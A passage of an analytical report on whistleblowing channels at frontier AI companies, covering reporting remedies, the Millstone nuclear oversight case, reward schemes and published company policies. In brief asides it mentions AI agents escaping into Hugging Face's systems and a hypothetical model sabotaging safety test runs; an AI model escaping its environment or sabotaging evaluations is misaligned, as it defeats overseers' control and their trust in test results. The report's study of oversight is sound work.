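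The sample has other limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American. With 30 cases, the margin of error on a figure of 57 percent would be about 18 percentage points either way, even if the cases represented all whistleblowers. Everyone in the sample eventually spoke up, so the results can't show which worry keeps other people silent. The study is much better evidence of what whistleblowers worry about than of how often those worries come true.

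### What AI company staff have said

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project founded in 2024, supports staff at frontier AI companies who want to raise concerns. Current and former staff have told AIWI that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected an official report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

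People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may be more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews help identify causes of distrust but not how common they are. AIWI has also developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, with questions about barriers to speaking up. The survey could give a better estimate of how common these causes are, though its respondents may not be typical either.

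AIWI has also published 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, chosen from more than 70 it reviewed. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside. The other 16 cases reached the public anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI judged that in each of these, no internal channel existed for the concern, or the channels were inadequate or were part of the complaint. It relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side, so the cases are weaker evidence about the channels than about where insiders chose to go.

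In one of the anonymous cases, according to AIWI's summary, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information. Companies have good reasons to look for people who leak trade secrets, but an employee who knows such a tool exists may doubt that any report will stay anonymous. The company could reduce that doubt by blocking the tool from reading the concerns office's files and having an outsider audit the searches.

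Disputed dismissals also discourage staff from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI alleged misconduct, which the executive denied, and said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns. In October, three more former employees said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR).

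*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's co-leader, Koch (2026), argued that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, and neither can most of OpenAI's staff. Staff may become more cautious about reporting concerns even if every dismissal was justified. An inquiry by someone both sides accept would help more than another denial.

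Some companies have also reacted badly to questions about their channels. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies (2025), which asks frontier AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. One AI company responded to AIWI's campaigning with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

### Remedies and the evidence for them

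Feedback is probably the easiest way to counter the expectation that nothing will be done. The reporter learns what the investigator found and what the company fixed, even if details of any discipline remain private. Lieberman and colleagues recommended more consistent feedback for people who reported to the NRC. Feedback reaches only people who have already reported, but published outcomes can also persuade those who are still deciding. Admitting that a repair is unfinished makes the completed ones more believable, so a useful quarterly notice might read: "We received 14 safety concerns. We have confirmed six and fixed five. The sixth, a faulty test monitor, has been open since May."

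Most companies promise not to retaliate, but few employees can check whether the promise holds. OpenAI's 2026 policy provides for a follow-up 30 to 45 days after the company closes a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). That is a good start, but a poor appraisal or a missed promotion may come ten months later. It would be better to follow up at three, six and 12 months with everyone who reports a concern, and to compare their pay and ratings with those of similar colleagues.

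Comparing reporters' appraisals with those of other staff can reveal retaliation that no individual could prove. Suppose 20 people reported concerns last year, and six of them then received a lower appraisal than before. If appraisals normally fall for 10 percent of staff, we would expect two, and the chance of six or more is about 1 percent. This pattern needs investigating even if each manager has a plausible explanation, though it is not proof, because reporters may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The reviewer must keep the list of reporters from their managers, or the check will cause the leak that staff fear.

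Penalizing people who retaliate directly addresses staff's fear of retaliation. Lieberman's team recommended that the NRC consider acting against the individual responsible, and that Congress raise the maximum fine to $500,000 a day. The team thought a fine affected a power company mainly through bad publicity. An individual penalty seems more likely to change a manager's behaviour, because the company cannot pay to undo a ban or a lost promotion. Such a penalty deters other managers and reassures staff only if they hear about it.

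The team also proposed a "holding period". When a worker alleged retaliation, the employer would voluntarily maintain their pay and benefits until it had resolved the matter, or at least until the Department of Labor had finished investigating. Retaliation could still happen, but it would do much less harm because a worker could contest a dismissal without running out of money. Employers would sometimes end up paying people they had dismissed for good reasons. To give employers some reason to accept that cost, the NRC would count the holding period as a mitigating factor if it later found retaliation.

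Independent advice helps people who suspect that whoever receives their report serves the company. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, even internally, because early choices can affect which protections apply. A lawyer can also explain what a confidentiality agreement really forbids. For technical doubts, AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Beri and Baker also recommended an advice service, partly because the whistleblowers they studied often seemed too distressed to make good decisions. Offering advice is sensible, but neither source measures whether people who get it fare better.

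Training is the obvious remedy when staff don't know about a reporting channel. In the Australian survey described earlier, large companies that repeatedly trained staff received more reports. But training cannot give staff a good reason to trust the people who receive their reports, so a company whose staff already know about the hotline and avoid it will gain little from another course.

These remedies are plausible, but much of the support for them comes from reasoning and expert opinion. The fullest test of several remedies together took place at a nuclear plant in the 1990s, under outside oversight.

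### Millstone

By the end of March 1996, all three reactors at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut were shut down. One had stopped for refuelling in November, and the company had shut down the other two because of problems with safety equipment. Over about a decade, workers and others had brought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, and the agency had confirmed many of them.

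The company already knew that its staff distrusted it. Its own studies had found similar problems since 1991, including that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns. It had not carried out the studies' recommendations effectively. An NRC review group also reported that employees believed the managers responsible for retaliation had not been properly disciplined.

On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company, Northeast Nuclear Energy, to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation before it restarted any reactor. It also had to hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan. The terms in NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) are a useful model:

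- The NRC had to approve the overseer, whose staff could not have worked on the activities they would be judging.
- The overseer had free access to the site and could investigate individual cases of alleged retaliation.
- It reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least quarterly, so managers could not soften the findings first.
- The company had to answer every recommendation.
- Oversight would end only when the company's performance satisfied the NRC.

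The company chose Little Harbor Consultants. Their contract barred them from other work at the parent company's facilities for 12 months after the order closed, so they had less reason to write flattering reports to win future business.

A group of volunteers, including contractors and union representatives, designed the company's plan. The employee concerns program grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25. A panel of employees monitored the program and surveyed about 300 people every quarter.

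In July 1997 the consultants reported that the new program was not resolving concerns consistently and that some employees had lost confidence in it. That summer managers punished two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then reversed the decision as inappropriate. The company responded by creating an Executive Review Board. Before a manager could reprimand, suspend, demote or dismiss anyone, the board had to consider whether the action might be retaliation or might frighten other staff. This seems to be one of the best ideas from Millstone because it can stop retaliation before anyone has to prove it.

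The company set four conditions for restart: employees had to be willing to raise concerns, managers had to resolve them, the concerns program had to deal with those that managers had not resolved, and line management had to correct departments where the climate was poor. The consultants compared these with 12 signs of a healthy safety culture and graded each from red to green. They interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every department. The figures below come from Callan (1998), *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, in which the NRC's senior staff official supported restart.

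| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns brought to the company | 96 (1996) | 199 (1997) |
| Of these, found true by April 1998 | 53 | 109 |
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 (1996) | 74 (1997) |
| Average staff rating of managers, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 (November 1996) | 5.80 (November 1997) |
| Areas with a known climate problem | 33 (mid-1997) | 9 (March 1998) |

The first two rows are the most persuasive. Concerns brought to the company doubled, but the share it found true stayed at 55 percent, so the extra reports were apparently no less accurate. The number of outside reports for each inside one fell from 0.74 to 0.37, and then to 0.21 in the first two months of 1998, when the company received 47 concerns and the NRC ten. Workers had begun to use the internal route much more but had not yet abandoned the external one. The NRC's count alone would not have shown this, because Millstone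 still had more allegations than any other nuclear site in 1997.

The last row is less reliable because the company had stopped listing an area as a problem if it noticed trouble there early and began to deal with it. The total could therefore fall without any improvement. NRC staff warned that, after this change, the number might no longer be useful.

The consultants also found that 88 percent of the people they contacted about the concerns program would use it again, though this figure leaves out anyone who had never trusted the program enough to try it. By April 1998 the consultants rated all four conditions acceptable. The NRC's commissioners authorised restart in June, and Unit 3 started up in July.

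The improvement lasted at least for a while. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Callan's successor, Travers (1999), reported that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four to five months, with the consultants much less involved. He recommended ending the oversight but acknowledged "some fragility" in the programs, especially with a reorganisation under way. One commissioner, Diaz (1999), agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* that the improvement had been sustained.

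Critics were less convinced. At the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999), its chairman, Shirley Jackson, said some people had accused the agency, which judged the company's recovery, of trying to whitewash the harassment of employees. She had just received an Inspector General's report on how NRC staff had handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and had ordered a response to the "potentially significant issues" it raised.

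The company also wanted to keep the consultants for occasional assessments, which meant removing the 12-month bar on future work from their contract. The NRC did not object, because local people trusted the consultants and their reports had been critical. But the bar protects an overseer's independence only if the overseer expects it to be enforced. A regulator that copies this rule should either refuse to waive it or be the one to appoint the overseer for later work.

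Millstone shows that a workforce with good reasons for distrust can start using an internal channel within about a year, but not which remedy was responsible. The company replaced senior managers, retrained supervisors, hired investigators and accepted outside oversight in the same period, and there was no comparable plant without these changes to compare it with. The company also could not sell electricity from its reactors until the NRC was satisfied, and the consultants described the resources used as extraordinary. An organisation that copies the hotline and the training without facing a similar penalty for failure should expect less improvement.

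### Financial rewards

A reward can compensate staff for the risk of reporting. The usual American model is the SEC's program, which awards whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions. Beri and Baker want a similar program for AI. They found that money was one motive in eight of their 30 cases, although only four of the whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them. They also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. They suggest paying more than the SEC's percentages, unless the sanctions are very large, because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers.

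One objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if investigators reject them, since companies then still have a reason to obey the rules. This seems right about deterrence, but it underestimates the work of sorting reports, and delays give people another reason to expect inaction. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and similar reports in fiscal 2024, and 47 people received awards. Critics estimate that only 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, which would mean about 500 or more per person each year.

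Rewards might also weaken the sense of duty that already leads people to speak up. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample appeared to have a moral motive. Beri and Baker report that experiments conflict on whether rewards have this effect, but conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

For AI safety, the most serious problem with awards based on a percentage of sanctions is that a dangerous release that breaks no law leads to no sanction, and so no award. Even where there is a sanction, it may be too small. An employee with $2 million of equity at stake would need a sanction of about $6.7 million to recover that sum at 30 percent, and more after allowing for the chance of getting no award. A percentage also pays more once the harm, and therefore the penalty, has grown, which gives employees a reason to wait when the aim is an early warning.

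A better reward program for AI whistleblowers might pay a percentage award for proven violations and a fixed amount for reports that lead a regulator to correct a serious danger, even if no one broke the law. It should also pay people who told their employer first, so that they do not lose money by giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Rewards cannot replace the other remedies, because an employee who expects the regulator to do nothing also expects no award.

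### Whether to report inside the company first

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. These lawyers are "required to act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower," the center says in a passage quoted by AIWI. An internal report can also alert a guilty manager, and an employee who reports only internally can lose the protection of the Dodd-Frank Act.

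Lieberman and colleagues took the opposite view of ordinary safety problems in nuclear plants, because the people responsible can fix those problems at once. Stubben and Welch found that more internal reports were linked to fewer later lawsuits, which also fits this view but does not prove it.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and others that found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share depends on how many people report internally, so it doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 950 of 1,000 people report internally and 50 externally, and 10 percent of each group suffer retaliation, internal reporters will make up 95 of the 100 cases even though both routes are equally risky. The published cases of AI whistleblowers have a different flaw, because they leave out problems that companies quietly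 fixed.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to follow people with similar concerns from their first report, whether or not the case became public. They would record how long the danger lasted, whether the person suffered retaliation, and whether the evidence survived. A study would need about 200 people on each reporting route to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between retaliation rates of 10 and 20 percent. It would be unethical to assign people to a route at random, but a support group could offer extra legal advice to a random half of those who contact it and see whether this changed their choices and outcomes.

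The two sides partly have different cases in mind. A technician with a leaking valve and a responsive supervisor would lose time by going to a regulator first. A researcher who believes the chief executive is hiding test results has little to gain from telling the chief executive's lawyer. AIWI suggests insiders ask whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, how the company has treated people who spoke up before, and how independent the reporting office is. If the answers are reassuring, reporting internally first seems reasonable, ideally after getting advice. If managers already know and have chosen to do nothing, or the danger is imminent, reporting outside the company is usually better. Where the law protects both routes, an employee can also use both on the same day.

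### Trust and performance

Companies often respond to distrust by promoting the reporting channel, which can do harm if the channel is bad. In an invented example, a company's channel resolves 10 percent of the concerns it receives, and 20 percent of the people who use it suffer retaliation. For the regulator, the figures are 40 percent and 10 percent. If a publicity campaign persuades people to report internally instead of to the regulator, and the channel has not improved, their concerns are less likely to be resolved and they are more likely to suffer retaliation.

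| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the company | 20 | 70 |
| Report to the regulator | 30 | 10 |
| Stay silent | 50 | 20 |
| Concerns resolved | 14 | 11 |
| People who suffer retaliation | 7 | 15 |

Fewer dangers were fixed after the campaign and twice as many people were punished, so the employees who had distrusted the channel were right. The company would probably still call the campaign a success, because internal reports more than tripled and fewer people stayed silent.

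A company should aim for staff to have an accurate view of its channel, even if that means they trust it less. It can survey staff on how often they think a safety report leads to action, and compare their answers with its records. If staff guess 20 percent and an outside reviewer confirms that the true figure is 60 percent, publishing the result could bring in warnings that the company is now missing. If the true figure is lower than staff believe, the company needs to tell them so and direct urgent concerns elsewhere until it has fixed the channel.

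It makes sense for the company to start with steps that don't require anyone to take a risk. It can repair broken links and phone lines of the kind Soltes found, appoint a recipient whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, and run trial reports. It can then invite routine safety concerns, publish what happened to them, and let an outsider check how the people who raised them fared a year later. The company would have grounds to ask a frightened employee to rely on the channel only after it had done these things.

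## Assessing the channels of AI companies

People outside an AI company can't read its case files or interview its staff, so they have to judge its reporting channel mostly from what it publishes. OpenAI has published the most. Its 13-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), dated 12 January, replaced a three-page version from 2024. Any gaps in the new policy are not evidence that OpenAI's channel is worse than those of companies that keep their policies private.

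### OpenAI's policy

In the table below, "shown" would mean that OpenAI has published evidence that a feature works in practice. "Promised" means that the policy provides for it, and "absent" means that the policy does not.

| Feature | What the policy provides | Mark | Evidence that would raise the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers employees, interns and contractors | Promised | Number of reports from each group |
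| Recipients | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security and an anonymous line | Promised | Results of trial reports |
| AI safety category | A separate review, with possible escalation to a board committee | Promised | Share of serious concerns that decision makers read before deciding |
| Time limits | Acknowledgement in two business days and an update in 30 days | Promised for misconduct, absent for AI safety | Deadlines for safety concerns, and the age of the oldest open case |
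| Retaliation check | Possible contact 30 to 45 days after some cases close | Promised, weakly | Reporters' appraisals and departures over the next year |
| Independence | A check for conflicts of interest before an investigation | Absent beyond that check | Who appoints the head of Compliance and who can dismiss them |
| Appeals | Nothing | Absent | A named person outside Compliance who hears appeals |
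| Confidentiality | Sharing only with people who need to know | Promised | An outside audit of who opened case files |
| Legal force | A ban on retaliation, but no stated right to enforce it | Absent | A matching clause in employment contracts |
| Reporting to the board | Compliance may inform a committee | Absent as a regular duty | A fixed schedule and a published summary |

No feature qualifies as "shown". The anonymous Integrity Line comes closest because it has existed since April 2024, according to the statement OpenAI (2026) published with the policy. But the statement doesn't give the number of people who have used the line or the outcomes of their reports.

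The time limits are less useful for safety staff than they first appear, because OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns and sets deadlines only for misconduct. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and may escalate the matter, but it has no deadline. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation". In its January 2026 review, AIWI credited OpenAI with the new deadlines but did not mention that they apply only to misconduct.

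Which route applies can depend on intent. OpenAI classes an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists a failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe AI risks, as a safety concern. An engineer who discovers a skipped test will often not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose. But violations of law also count as misconduct, so if the skipped test breaches the framework that California's SB 53 requires the company to follow, the engineer can cite the statute and ask for a formal investigation.

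Neither route would have guaranteed an update in time in the invented case of Joan Pell, who reported on 2 March that test results were missing, before a board decision on 24 March. The company would have had to update her by 1 April if it handled her report as misconduct, and would have had no deadline if it handled it as a safety concern.

The safety review sensibly requires Compliance to determine whether "the right decision makers" are acting "based on sufficient information", which was in doubt in Pell's case. But the experts Compliance consults might include the people who wrote the release paper, and Compliance can end the review by concluding that the appropriate people are already handling the decision. OpenAI could make the review safer by requiring at least one expert from outside the project and sending the reporter's original words to the decision makers.

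OpenAI's confidentiality protections are stronger for anonymous reports than for named ones. OpenAI states that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, and it can exchange messages with the person through the line. When people give their names, only the appendix for the EU requires OpenAI to get their explicit consent before revealing their identity. The company could easily extend that rule to everyone.

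Security can receive and investigate reports, but it is a less reassuring recipient because the policy also treats mishandling restricted data and disclosing confidential information as misconduct. The same team could therefore treat someone who copies test logs to support a warning as both a reporter and a suspect. The conflict check might catch this, but a rule separating the two inquiries would be more dependable.

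OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception like this is necessary, because otherwise anyone who filed a report would be immune from criticism. But a hostile manager will usually describe a bad appraisal as performance management, and OpenAI says only that it "may" contact the reporter about a month after the case closes. OpenAI would need to compare reporters' appraisals with those of their colleagues to detect this kind of retaliation.

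AIWI also pointed out that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they say so and the employment contract does not take those rights away. Standard American contracts let a company dismiss staff at will. An employee would therefore have to rely on statutes such as SB 53. AIWI added that the policy does not stop OpenAI from using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of a report out of a later retaliation case. The policy is clearer about outside reporting. Staff may go to regulators, Congress or California's attorney general without telling OpenAI first.

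AIWI found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It did not say how many of the eight were only partially addressed, so if a partial improvement counts as half, the score could be from 31 percent (4 ÷ 13) to 62 percent (8 ÷ 13). AIWI called this assessment preliminary. OpenAI had told AIWI that the revision was under way before the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much of the improvement AIWI caused.

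Some of the remaining gaps concern SB 53's requirements. The policy doesn't mention monthly updates during an investigation or quarterly reports to directors, although AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might provide them in practice. But the policy opens the anonymous line to all staff, while SB 53 requires one only for a narrow group.

### Anthropic's policy on its own safety rules

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public commitments on managing catastrophic risk. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic had not published its separate policies on other kinds of misconduct.

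Sending reports to the officer in charge of the safety commitments helps because that person should understand a technical warning quickly, but the same officer may have approved the work in question. A complaint that both the officer and the president knew about a breach would need a third recipient, preferably a director.

The channel's reach also depends on what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, includes sections on risk reports and external review. An employee can report a clear breach if Anthropic omits a required part of a risk report. But if the next version weakens a commitment, conduct that breaches the current one may no longer be reportable through this channel, however dangerous it is. OpenAI's broader category of AI safety concerns is better in this respect.

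Anthropic does better than OpenAI on measurement, which OpenAI's policy does not address. Anthropic promises to monitor compliance with its policy and to use both internal and external reviews. AIWI called this a first among frontier companies. It also noted that Anthropic had earlier informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR, an independent AI evaluator. If Anthropic published figures regularly, its promise would move to "shown".

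### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had still not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's in January 2026. Some information about these policies comes from a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The survey asked companies to describe their own policies. The published answers do not include Meta's.

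| Companies' own answers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of concern covered, out of five | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Protection for reporting outside | Full | Full | Full | Limited |
| Technical protection for anonymous reporters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Defined penalties for retaliators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specific remedies for people who suffer retaliation | No | No | No | No |

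The five kinds of concern were violations of law, breaches of the company's safety framework, dangers that break no rule, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI to outsiders. xAI covered only violations of law. OpenAI left out misleading statements, which were the central problem in the Davis-Besse letter, though its January policy invites reports of unlisted misconduct.

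The last row is perhaps the most revealing, because none of the four companies reported a policy that specified compensation, reinstatement or a transfer for someone who suffered retaliation. Three define what happens to the retaliator, but an employee deciding whether to speak will also want to know what happens to their own job.

These answers need checking against the policies themselves. Asked about outside disclosures, including those to accredited journalists and civil society groups, OpenAI claimed "full" protection. But its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, and its January policy doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, except in limited circumstances in the EU. We can see the discrepancy only because OpenAI publishes its policy.

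Google DeepMind gave the most impressive answer on time limits. It reported acknowledging concerns within seven days, giving an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and said that people who raise concerns have a right to escalate them inside and outside the company if it misses a deadline. It cited Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. Outsiders cannot read the internal policies, so they cannot check most of the answers against the text. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its publication campaign, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. That evaluation may have examined different documents, but it is a reason not to accept the survey answers without further evidence.

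xAI explained to the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July 2025 that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason for secrecy, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies written mainly for the people who work for them. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions in December 2025 about whether they would publish theirs.

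### What publication achieves

In its campaign, AIWI asks companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how the whistleblowers fared. The campaign has more than 35 signatories. AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets. This seems right for the procedures, but less so for details of individual cases.

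If a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, staff can read it at home without asking anyone for it. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when an employee took the company's whistleblowing training, so a frightened employee might well avoid it.

The main objection to assessing published policies is that a company can publish an excellent one and ignore it. Results are harder to fake, and some companies already publish them. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. When there are few cases, the statistics could reveal who made a report, but an AI company could reduce this risk by combining two years of figures or leaving out the department.

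OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, introduced a framework for disclosing cases where the company's models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports on such behaviour. OpenAI could also state in each report whether any employee had warned of the problem beforehand and who received the warning. A few honest entries of that kind would reveal more about its whistleblower channel than a longer written policy would.

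### Two disputed sets of dismissals

OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denied. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation.

The timing is some evidence of retaliation, but its strength depends on how often she raised objections. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that such a dismissal has a 20 percent chance of being retaliation before we consider the timing, and that 80 percent of retaliatory dismissals come within weeks of an objection. If only 10 percent of unrelated dismissals come that soon after an objection, the timing raises the chance of retaliation to 67 percent. But raising objections is part of a safety executive's job. If 60 percent of unrelated dismissals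 also come that soon after an objection, the chance rises only to 25 percent. Timing is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation against safety staff than against most other employees.

More useful evidence would include the date of the discrimination complaint, who decided to dismiss her, what they knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of similar conduct. A court could order the company to produce those records. Without them, outsiders can't reasonably conclude whether OpenAI retaliated.

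The second dispute concerns Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI accused in October of mishandling sensitive information. The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the escape of its AI agents into Hugging Face's systems. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Koch and his co-authors reported Wang's account that an IT error gave her access to an executive's email, and that she opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

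Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. But the company did not publicly specify what each person had done. The researchers may have broken a rule, or OpenAI may have applied a vague rule unfairly. Either way, the limits on contact with evaluators were too unclear to prevent a damaging dispute with people whose work involved such contact. A written list of what each researcher could share, agreed before the METR investigation began, would have made it much easier to determine whether anyone had broken a rule.

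The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and published it. The policy offers no appeal to anyone outside the teams that investigate misconduct. An appeal might not have changed the decision, but it would have tested the evidence without either side having to argue on social media. It seems fair to treat these cases as evidence that the channel lacks an appeal, not as proof that OpenAI broke its promise not to retaliate.

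### How far the nuclear model transfers

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can watch the work and talk to staff. No US agency has resident inspectors at an AI company. Independent evaluators can do part of this job. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next month that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". But METR was there at OpenAI's invitation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argued that nobody outside the companies yet has a say in which incidents they disclose.

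A company could make its evaluators more independent by giving them a fixed term, a right to publish, and permission to speak privately with any staff member. It could also promise not to discipline anyone over those conversations without an outside review. These measures would still be weaker than inspection under a statute, because the company could decline to renew the evaluators' contract.

A bigger difference is that an American AI company does not need a licence to train or release a model. Millstone's owner had to satisfy the NRC about its treatment of workers before it could restart a reactor, but a frightened workforce does not automatically delay an AI company's income. According to Koch et al., two days before the October firings OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally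 binding", but that does not make it legally enforceable.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have also been planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Such a body could require its members to let outsiders survey their staff, but a company that disliked the result could presumably leave, which Millstone's owner could not do. A board could create a stronger incentive by refusing to approve a release while a serious safety concern remained unanswered.

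#### Counting reports from 60 people

The NRC's screening rule compares the number of allegations from each reactor site. This method is much less useful for a safety team of 60 people. US reactor sites averaged 2.8 onsite allegations in 2024. At an assumed 800 workers per site, that is about 0.35 per 100 workers, or 0.21 a year for a team of 60. The table shows how often such a team would produce no reports, using the same Poisson model as before. The last two rows start from NAVEX's median of 1.65 internal reports per 100 staff.

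| Team of 60 | Average reports a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator, at the nuclear rate | 0.21 | 81% |
| The same team, half as willing to report | 0.11 | 90% |
| The same team, with three times as many problems | 0.63 | 53% |
| Internal reports, at NAVEX's median rate | 0.99 | 37% |
| The same team, half as willing to report | 0.50 | 61% |

In each of the first three rows, the most likely number of reports to a regulator in a year would be zero, even though one team is more frightened and another faces more danger. At the nuclear rate, the chance of seeing no reports would fall to 5 percent only after 14 years. Internal reports are more frequent, but a year without any is still only weak evidence of fear.

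The team's small size makes interviews much easier, though. An outsider could interview each of the 60 people for half an hour in a total of 30 hours, less than the minimum the NRC proposed for one of its own inspections. Interviewing everyone also prevents managers from choosing the participants or working out who asked to speak. This matters in AI safety teams, where only three or four people may know about a particular test and a colleague can easily guess who reported it.

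#### Disagreement about danger

NRC staff can often check a worn seal against a specification. AI companies have fewer settled standards, and two competent researchers may disagree about whether the same test result should stop a release. OpenAI warns staff that good-faith disagreements may remain after a review. Counting every such disagreement as a failure of the channel would be unreasonable.

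But most safety concerns also contain facts that someone can check, such as whether 60 of 200 tests crashed. Whether the remaining 140 are enough to justify release is a judgement. OpenAI's informal review is a reasonable way to handle that judgement but a poor way to check the facts. A company could investigate the facts on a deadline, as the NRC does with an allegation, and attach the disagreement to the decision paper, as the NRC does with a non-concurrence. These procedures need no licence or resident inspector, so they are among the easiest parts of the nuclear model to copy.

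### Help from outside the company

AIWI's Third Opinion service puts insiders' anonymous questions to independent experts, whom the insiders help choose. The service is most useful to people who are unsure whether they have found a real problem. AIWI also directs people to free legal help and defence grants.

An expert could tell someone like Pell whether it is normal to exclude crashed runs from a safety test, but would need to see the confidential logs to say whether the model sabotaged these runs. So the service can help a person decide whether to investigate further or make a report, but it can't confirm the danger. The question may also reveal who asked it if very few people work on that kind of test.

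Psst is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. Psst and Third Opinion contributed to the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, which urged Congress to pass Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Their advocacy reflects the limits of support groups, which can help an employee find a lawyer or a reporter but cannot order a company to open its records, postpone a release or reinstate anyone.

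A support group could also hold sealed accounts and act only when two people describe the same problem, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This works better for widely known problems. If six people know about a danger and each has a 20 percent chance of submitting an account, the chance that at least two will do so is 34 percent. If only two people know, the chance is 4 percent. The group would therefore need to let a lone witness with an urgent warning ask for immediate help.

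Staff should take legal advice before showing documents to any of these groups. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government authorities, but charities and technical experts are not government authorities. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers, so an employee who sends a confidential file to an independent expert could be unprotected. It is safer to speak to a lawyer first, then ask the expert a general question, and let the lawyer decide which documents should go to a regulator.
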